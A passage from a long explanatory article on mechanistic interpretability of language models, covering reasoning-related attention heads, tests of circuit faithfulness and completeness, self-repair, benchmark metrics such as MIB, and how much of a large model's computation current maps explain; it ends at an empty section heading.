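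There is also little evidence on how model size itself affects these circuits. Chinchilla's smaller versions can't do the letter task, so they have no working circuit to compare with the large model's. Chinchilla predates grouped-query attention, which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 uses. But researchers studied the two models on different tasks with different tests, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that change. Apart from an MIT study of models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, there is little work on attention circuits for reasoning in models above 70 billion parameters.

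### When the model writes its reasoning down

The experiments so far cover a single forward pass. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 write a chain of thought before they answer. The chain can run to thousands of tokens, each requiring its own forward pass.

A model can avoid the problem of a first hop that comes too late by writing down that hop's result. Once it has written "Texas", that word enters the first layer on the next pass, so the model can use all its layers to look up the capital. Back-patching did something similar artificially.

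The text therefore works as one form of memory. Later positions can also attend to the vectors at earlier positions, which may contain more information than the words do.

Written reasoning multiplies the work of mapping circuits. A chain of 2,000 tokens in a model with 5,120 heads involves over 10 million head outputs, and the heads that matter for one token may not matter for the next. So far, researchers have either concentrated on the tokens where the model makes a real choice or measured how attention links whole parts of the text.

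### Heads for choosing facts and rules

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, took the first approach. They gave logic problems with 8 to 18 facts and rules to four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models had to write each step in a fixed format that names the facts used, the rule applied and the conclusion. Most tokens in these steps were easy to predict, and the models were unsure mainly when they had to choose a fact, decide whether to add another, or choose a rule.

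For each kind of choice, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts in which changing a fact or rule changes the choice. They patched heads at the changed text to find those that read the information, and patched heads just before the choice to find those that use it. The reading heads were mostly in earlier layers. Rule selection depended on very few heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right rule by over 30 percentage points on average.

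They then set the top heads to zero throughout the text. Removing the heads for all three choices, about 3% of all heads, reduced the share of correct reasoning steps to nearly zero, while removing a random 3% did far less damage. The effect also appeared on two established logic benchmarks. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, fell to 44.6% on one with two possible answers and 29.2% on one with three, both close to chance. It still wrote in the right format, but its steps no longer made sense.

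The 3% depends on how many heads Nguyen and colleagues chose to remove, so it doesn't measure the circuit's size. They removed the top five heads (eight in Phi-4) for each of six roles, which comes to 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, or 2.9%.

Removing the heads also affects more than deduction. The paper's introduction says that performance on MMLU fell only slightly, but the results section reports that removing all three sets lowered it substantially more than removing random heads did. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the model also uses the deduction heads to answer general questions. The result could equally mean that the heads have other functions, or that setting them to zero disrupts the model more generally.

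In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to sort attention heads by the kind of thinking they support. They had GPT-4o break questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with one of eight functions, such as retrieval or logical reasoning. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the outputs of a model's heads, then reduced the outputs of the heads the classifier relied on most to almost zero.

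When Ma and colleagues silenced the chosen heads in Llama-3.1-8B, only 5% of answers to logical-reasoning questions stayed roughly the same, compared with 55% when they silenced random heads. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the chosen heads had about the same effect as silencing random ones, leaving 22% and 20% of answers roughly the same, respectively. The heads' labels can also be misleading, since silencing the "retrieval" heads in Llama-3.1-8B changed slightly more of the knowledge-recall answers than silencing the "recall" heads did.

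### Heads that link the answer to the reasoning

A model could write out a chain of thought but reach its answer some other way. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, examined this in three distilled versions of R1, smaller models of up to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained to imitate the original. Allowing these models to reason raised their accuracy on a set of maths problems by about 10%, compared with about 5% for the full R1.

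Zhang and colleagues then measured how much attention each head pays from the answer to the reasoning. They call the ten heads that pay the most "reasoning-focus heads", and these were mostly in the middle layers. In the examples they plotted, such a head attends to the beginning of the reasoning when the model starts its answer, and its attention moves forward through the reasoning as the answer progresses. Its attention often stops near words like "wait" or "alternatively", where the model starts to check its work or try another solution. Few of the reasoning-focus heads were among the top induction heads.

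A head can also score highly just because the reasoning is long. Some heads in early layers did so by spreading their attention almost evenly over earlier tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the model's activations at key reasoning tokens could reliably flip the answer, and that the information apparently passed through the middle layers. This is good evidence that the answers in these tests depended on the written reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning-focus heads, because the intervention changed activations at the tokens they read from and not the heads themselves.

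*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads that focus on particular sentences within the reasoning. For every head, Bogdan and colleagues measured how much attention each sentence receives from later text and calculated the kurtosis of these values, which is high when a few are far above the rest. The kurtosis is about 8 if a head favours one sentence out of ten and treats the other nine alike, but only 1 if it favours five of the ten equally. Some heads scored highly across many chains of thought, and the paper calls these receiver heads.

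Receiver heads generally favour the same sentences, which *Thought Anchors* treats as the steps that matter most to the rest of the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses this to give each sentence a broadcasting score, which is the attention it receives through the receiver heads from sentences several steps later. The score doesn't depend on the type of sentence, so a plan, a calculation or a check could each score highly.

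A comparison of a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model with its base model suggested that the reasoning model's receiver heads focus more narrowly on single sentences. Switching off receiver heads also reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads, so receiver heads matter for getting the right answer. But switching off a head removes everything it does. To show that the heads help by attending to those particular sentences, researchers would have to block only the attention from later text to those sentences and leave the rest of each head working.

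## How a circuit is tested for completeness

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, including backup parts. *A Implies B* identified 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B that can produce the right answer while every other head is frozen, but the model may have other heads that can do the same job. If a map leaves those out, someone relying on it might wrongly expect the model to lose the ability when the mapped heads are removed.

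### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues proposed judging a circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit is ablated. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without a set of components $K$.

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a normalised version:

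$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\emptyset)}{F(M) - F(\emptyset)}$$

Here $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. A normalised faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. If the logit difference is 5 for the model, 4 for the circuit and 1 for the empty circuit, the circuit has 80% of the model's logit difference but a normalised faithfulness of only 75%.

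A circuit is complete if it still agrees with the model after the same components are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this incompleteness score should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. For every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other circuit components for which this minimality score is large:

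$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

(Wang and colleagues print this formula in two ways, and this is the one that fits their own example.)

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. Suppose that head A does a task and head B takes over only if A fails. The full model scores 4, the empty circuit scores 0, and a circuit containing only A scores 4, so that circuit is perfectly faithful. Removing A from both the circuit and the model drops the circuit's score to 0, but the model still scores 3.5 because of B. The difference, 3.5, is the incompleteness score.

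Adding B to the circuit closes the gap. Removing B while A still works doesn't change the score, so the minimality test allows other components to be removed first. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the score from 3.5 to 0, which shows that B belongs in the circuit.

Li and Subramani separately measure two properties that these criteria don't cover: whether the same heads recur across examples of a task, and whether those heads matter more to that task than to others.

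### How the GPT-2 circuit did

Wang and colleagues applied the criteria to their 26-head circuit. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit works roughly as follows:

1. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record that the name is repeated. Induction heads provide the same information by another route, with help from heads that attend to the previous token.
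2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the last position. They write it into the queries of the name movers, which then pay less attention to "John".
3. Name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two negative name movers counteract the third step by lowering the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

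When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, they expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started to copy the name. The researchers added the eight heads with the largest effects to the circuit as backup name movers. Only four of the eight closely resembled ordinary name movers before the knockout. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two favoured "John".

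The finished circuit had an average logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it reached about 87% of the model's performance. It also passed the minimality test, although some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the model's total.

The results for completeness were mixed. Wang and colleagues removed ten random subsets of the circuit, then each class of heads in turn, and the circuit's performance stayed close to the model's. They then searched for the subsets whose removal caused the largest gap between the two, building each subset one component at a time. The search found incompleteness scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues did not work out why they caused such large gaps.

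The researchers also tested a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so by this measure it was more faithful than the full circuit. Leaving out the negative heads may have offset other losses. Testing random subsets and whole classes of heads was enough to show the simpler circuit was incomplete, so adding the backups did improve the map. But the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

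### Too many subsets to check

A circuit with $n$ components has $2^n$ subsets, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. There are about 67 million subsets for 26 heads and about 35 trillion for the 45 components that Lieberum and colleagues identified in Chinchilla.

Researchers therefore have to sample subsets, which can prove that a circuit is incomplete but not that it is complete. A random subset contains half the circuit on average, and removing that much may break both the circuit and the model, leaving little difference between them. Removing a whole class of heads is a better test for backups to that class, but it depends on whether researchers sorted the heads correctly. A search that adds one component at a time can miss a gap that appears only when two particular heads are removed together.

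A test that takes less compute is to remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how badly the model then does. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this test. In the invented example, the model still scores 3.5 after A is removed, so the map is missing something. But if a task needs two heads working together, the model fails when either is removed, so a circuit with only one of them would pass. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness as well.

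### Self-repair

Backup name movers are an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues suspected it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

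McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways while a language model recalled facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They calculated how much the layer's output directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer, then ablated the layer and measured how far that score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the direct contribution, although it should have fallen by at least that much because later layers may also depend on the missing output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer.

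This can cause researchers to miss heads when they ablate them one at a time. In the invented example, ablating A lowers the model's score by only 0.5 points, although A normally provides all 4. Ablating B has no effect. A search that kept only heads with an effect above 1 point would miss both.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define the amount of repair as

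$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's score after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

When many of the heads in later layers were removed, the rest of the model partly compensated for the loss, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

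Some of this repair doesn't involve a backup at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor that depends on the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the factor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and no other component reacts, the right token's score changes by

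$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the score was 15, the head had added 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. More than half the loss seems to have been repaired, even though no other head has compensated. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for around 30% of self-repair, but treat the figure as a rough indication.

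Another cause is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last MLP block often made up for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct contribution.

There is also evidence that heads take over from one another. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. The backups also began to copy names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that both types of head respond to a signal that a name needs copying, and that the name movers normally remove this signal first. If so, "backup" describes what these heads do on one task rather than their purpose in the model.

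Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so even partly repaired ones should stand out. But heads near the cutoff could be wrongly included or left out, and some heads are repaired almost completely. To reduce misleading effects, they recommend freezing the rescaling factor, patching individual paths or avoiding zero ablation.

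### Recovering the backups

Chen and colleagues tried to find backups without testing every combination of components. They describe the ways in which inputs to a component can combine using three types of logic gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. In this invented example, two heads feed a component that affects the answer:

| Gate | Score with neither head | Score with one head | Score with both heads | Loss from corrupting one head | Gain from restoring one head |
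|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| ADDER | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Most automated searches start from the clean run and corrupt parts of it, so they can find AND and ADDER connections but miss some or all of the OR connections. A search that removes connections one by one drops the first of two OR connections it tests, then keeps the second because the first is no longer there as a backup, so its map depends on the order of the tests. Attribution patching scores each connection with the other still in place, so it can miss both.

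Chen and colleagues therefore search for connections twice, once by corrupting the clean run and once by restoring parts of the corrupted run. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the first search, OR if it appears only in the second, and ADDER if it appears in both. They tried this with three search methods on name completion and two other tasks in GPT-2 small.

Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by corruption alone, which suggests that the combined search found more of the backups. Its circuits also varied less across repeated runs with different random seeds. With one method, pairs of 1,000-connection circuits for name completion differed by about 90 fewer connections on average. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, as backups should, while AND gates usually joined heads with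 different functions.

Real components may not fit these types exactly. In the earlier example, A alone scores 4, B alone scores 3.5 and both together score 4, so they only approximate an OR gate. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps, and Chen and colleagues assume that both searches should keep the same number. The combined circuits were no more faithful than the ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mostly theoretical so far.

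### Why the same circuit can get different scores

The 87% score for the GPT-2 circuit depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues tested it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the circuit with small changes to the method, and some versions gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections but kept the original token positions and mean ablation, the median score was well over 100%. They find this worrying because this test best matches the original claim. Scores were lower when they replaced the average values with values from another prompt, and when they ablated at every token position.

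A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences across prompts before calculating a percentage, or calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average those. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, so the circuit scores 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit.

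The scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because its overshoots and undershoots on many individual prompts cancel out.

Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should ablate connections. Other choices change what the circuit is supposed to explain. Under zero ablation, a faithful circuit has to include the heads that predict a name will come next. Under mean ablation over similar sentences, it only has to determine which name.

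Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but it doesn't count when values are patched in from another input, because those values are identical. Earlier researchers had used patching to search for the circuit but zero ablation to define the correct one, which made the search methods look inaccurate. When Miller and colleagues used patching for both, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

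The incompleteness score uses the same $F$, so it depends on these choices too. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same method.

### A shared benchmark

MIB fixes many of these choices so that researchers can compare search methods fairly. It has four tasks (name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions) and four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. It also specifies the corrupted version of each prompt.

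Instead of scoring one circuit, Mueller and colleagues score circuits of many sizes. If $C_k$ is a circuit with a share $k$ of the model's connections, the two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits do the task well, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when they behave like the model. If faithfulness were 0.5 for circuits with less than half the model's connections and 1 for larger circuits, CPR would be 0.75 and CMD would be 0.25.

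CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the model by leaving out components such as the negative name movers. A high CPR can therefore mean that the circuit lacks parts the model uses. CMD treats performance above the model's as an error, so it better measures how closely a circuit matches the model.

Both measures also give very little weight to small circuits, which are the easiest to understand. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections cover only 1% of the range of $k$. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 1% but were perfect from 2% upwards would have a CMD below 0.02.

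Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known circuit, which let them check whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guessing would score 0.5 on average. The table compares these scores with some of the CMD results.

| Method | CMD, names, GPT-2 small | CMD, names, Llama 3.1 8B | CMD, harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Ranking of the known circuit |
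|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | not tested | not tested | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs was the best method overall on the two measures. The science questions were much harder to map than name completion, so success on name completion, the task researchers favour, may not carry over to other tasks.

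Researchers improved on some of these results in a 2025 competition based on MIB. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The best CPR scores came from a team that averaged the results of four search methods, but it reported scores only for GPT-2 small and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

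Another team did well on CMD, partly by discarding connections that helped on some data samples and hurt on others. In Llama 3.1 8B, its method had a CMD of only 0.01 for name completion but 0.45 for the colour questions, where ordinary edge attribution patching scored 0.09. Discarding inconsistent connections could also remove backups that matter on only some prompts.

CPR and CMD both measure faithfulness, so a circuit that omits a backup component can score as well as one that includes it. Checking how highly a method ranks the connections of a known circuit is a more direct test of whether it finds the right parts. Exact patching had the best CMD for name completion in GPT-2 small, but it ranked the known circuit worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran exact patching, which is slow, on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests each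 connection separately, so it may not predict the effect of ablating several together.

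## How much of a large model's computation the maps cover

A circuit that passes every completeness test still covers only one task, so it doesn't show how much of the whole model researchers have mapped. People who estimate that share often give a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of. The Algorithmic Bridge's *No One Knows How AI Works* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that we understand perhaps 3% of how neural networks work. Lin's *Researchers Map Attention Circuits in 70B Models, Revealing Interpretable Reasoning Paths*, a short web item that was online by June 2026, reports that a team from MIT and Stanford mapped 80% of the attention circuits responsible for reasoning in a 70-billion-parameter model.

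These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they could be counting different things. There are at least five possibilities:

- components named, meaning the share of heads, neurons or connections whose function researchers have described;
- behaviour recovered, meaning how much of the model's performance on one task a circuit reproduces;
- prompts explained, meaning the share of prompts for which researchers can trace how the model reached its answer;
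- activations reconstructed, meaning how closely a more readable replacement matches the numbers inside the model;
- tasks studied, as a share of everything the model can do.

### Heads, connections and weights

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 5,120 attention heads. Nguyen and colleagues disrupted deduction in smaller models by removing 3% of their heads. A circuit with the same share of Llama 3's heads would have about 154 heads, but it would make up a much smaller share of the model by other measures.

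| Unit | Whole model | 154-head circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 5,120 | 154 | 3% |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 12.9 million | at most 11,781 | 0.09% |
| Weights in the layers | 68.5 billion | about 363 million | 0.5% |
| MLP neurons | 2.3 million | none | 0% |

Multiplying the 64 × 64 head pairs between any two layers by the 3,160 ways to choose two of the 80 layers gives about 12.9 million pairs. An earlier head can feed a later head's queries, keys or values, and counting these links separately triples the total to 38.8 million. Only 16.2 million of those links are distinct, because groups of eight heads share their keys and values in this model. None of these totals includes routes that pass through an MLP block between heads.

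The weights follow from the sizes that Meta gives for the model. Each residual stream vector has 8,192 numbers, each layer has 28,672 MLP neurons, and the shared keys and values have 1,024 numbers each per layer. The query and output matrices are therefore 8,192 × 8,192, the key and value matrices are 8,192 × 1,024, and three matrices connect the MLP neurons to the stream:

$$\text{attention} = 2 \times 8192^2 + 2 \times 8192 \times 1024 \approx 151 \text{ million}$$

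$$\text{MLP} = 3 \times 8192 \times 28672 \approx 705 \text{ million}$$

Attention thus holds about 18% of each layer's weights. A perfect map of all 5,120 heads would leave out the other 82%.

A small share of a model's weights could still account for most of its performance on a task. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) hypothesize that reasoning in well-trained models comes mainly from attention's output projection, the matrix $W_O$ through which heads write to the residual stream, and that other parts contribute more to fluent dialogue. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, this matrix has about 67 million weights per layer, or 8% of the layer's total.

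If Shao and Wu are right, researchers could learn a lot about reasoning from a small part of the model. But they describe some of their evidence as circumstantial, and their hypothesis is hard to reconcile with a strict division of labour between parts of the model. The output projection only acts on what the heads have already retrieved, including information that MLP blocks wrote earlier. If changing this matrix improves or destroys a model's reasoning, that shows the matrix matters, but not that the other parts matter less. In GPT-2 small, for example, name completion depends on particular heads and also fails without the MLP blocks.

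Identifying which weights an ability depends on also falls far short of mapping how they produce it. The output projections of all 80 layers contain 5.4 billion weights, and Shao and Wu's hypothesis doesn't specify what those weights compute.

### What it means to name a neuron

Since most of the weights are in MLP blocks, a map of the whole model also has to cover the neurons. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, gave an unusually optimistic estimate in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (15 October 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter, thezvi. A neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each of these is called a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots.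 About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata argues that many neurons look polysemantic only because researchers haven't found what their uses have in common. One neuron in a language model fired on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. He thinks other neurons acquire new uses by branching out from old ones. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

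Whether the last example counts as one job depends partly on how "one job" is defined, and so does the 90% figure. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of its examples looked polysemantic to him. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

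In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, he interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz warns that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement, and the two figures come from different models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison within GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is only about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the change. A different standard for what counts as an interpreted neuron could explain some of it.

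Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covers a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of the MLP units. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of these units' neuron activations on each forward pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that researchers can concentrate on the times when a neuron fires strongly.

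AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's activity on each token. When the neuron was firing strongly, replacing its real output with these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

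These tests are much better than asking whether a label sounds plausible, but the 95% comes from an easy comparison. The description "years" would distinguish passages containing years from most random text, but it would miss details like the 1986 cutoff that Luger and colleagues found in an attention head. The test behind the 73% figure is harder, and it leaves more than a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained.

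Tigges and colleagues also examined how other neurons drive each neuron and how later components use its output. These connections matter because a list of labels doesn't explain how a model combines the labelled parts. Nanda's example is that a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 2.6 trillion pairs of neurons in different layers. The neurons also can't move information between tokens, so even perfect descriptions of all of them would leave out the attention heads that do.

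Ameisen and colleagues ran into this difficulty with the sum 36+59, although they used features instead of neurons. They could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so their descriptions were much better than usual. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added the final 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

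### Recovering a behaviour

Circuits score much higher on how much of a behaviour they recover. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads contains 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small but recovered 87% of the model's logit difference on name completion. The 13 heads from *A Implies B* kept 94% of Gemma-2-9B's logit difference on a deduction problem.

Each percentage applies to only one kind of prompt, and researchers can't add them up to get a figure for the whole model. A hundred circuits that each recovered 90% of a different task might reuse many of the same heads, and they would provide no information about a task nobody had tested.

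### Explaining individual prompts

An attribution graph covers even less of a model's computation than a task circuit, because it explains one token on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate rests on their own judgment of what was satisfying, and they say the share is hard to measure precisely.

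Lindsey and colleagues chose prompts that interested them, so the one-quarter figure doesn't estimate how much of Claude 3.5 Haiku's everyday work researchers can explain. Such an estimate would require sampling prompts from real use and agreeing beforehand on what counts as an explanation. The examples Lindsey and colleagues published are successes, and they warn that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

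Many of the omissions are deliberate. For example, a sum in the prompt activates some features that indicate only that the prompt is about numbers. These features are necessary, but they don't explain which number the model outputs, so the simplified diagrams often leave them out. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams account for.

A failure to find a mechanism is also hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that when the model writes rhyming poems, it often activates features for possible rhymes before starting a line. In one poem, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before a line that had to rhyme with "grab it". But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan ahead, or the replacement model lacks features for some of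 the words it plans to use.

Explaining how a model handles one prompt may not help much with the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features in larger sets tended to be more specialised. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the overlap they find between graphs as a lower bound on how much the underlying mechanisms generalise.

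Interpreting the graphs also takes time. When a graph works, Lindsey and colleagues can usually understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. At that rate, tracing every token in a 2,000-token chain of thought would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours, even if every graph worked. Researchers wouldn't need to trace every token, but they would need a way to know which ones they could skip.

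### Reconstructing the activations

Reconstruction is easier to measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely learned features reproduced the MLP outputs of two models. For a small 18-layer research model, the normalised error was about 11.5% with 10 million features, an average of 88 of them active on each token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was higher, at 21.7%, even with 30 million features and an average of 235 active.

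When the error is 21.7%, researchers would still have to work out what the features represent and how they interact to understand the other 78.3%. The measure covers only the MLP blocks, because the replacement model keeps the original attention layers.

Errors can also accumulate. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement for the 18-layer model without correcting it, its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of the tokens tested. The match would probably be better on ordinary text, because they tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.

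To measure how much of an attribution graph comes from error terms, they calculate the influence of every node on every other. Let $A_{ts}$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$, ignoring whether the effect is positive or negative. Adding up paths of every length gives the total influence:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Two scores measure how much of the model's computation a map covers. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without stopping at an error term, which stands for computation the map doesn't explain. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the most important nodes comes from something other than error terms.

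Completeness can be much higher than replacement. Suppose that every node gets 20% of its input from error terms, so the graph is 80% complete. If every path from the answer back to the prompt has three steps, only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the influence reaches the prompt. In one real graph from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. When they used a separate set of features for each layer, completeness was 0.78 but replacement fell to 0.37. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports average scores of 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement in two circuits that name capital cities.

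Pruning a graph to make it readable lowers its completeness score further. For one prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. Default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

Even a good reconstruction may describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original model and to the adjusted replacement that underlies their graphs, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. On a prompt that pairs Copenhagen with its country, Copenhagen and Denmark features appeared to reinforce each other repeatedly when the features were trained separately for each layer. The usual cross-layer features, which can write to many layers at once, gave a shorter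 and simpler graph that did not show this process.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a mechanism that other researchers had already studied. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should complete the second year with a number greater than 11. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower the scores of earlier ones, depending on the starting year. The replacement model predicted the right token 59% of the time, and Goodfire found features related to larger numbers. But one of the most influential features favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. It could raise the score of 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire wasn't sure why, and suggested that the feature might have a sensible effect only in combination with others.

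### Counting the tasks

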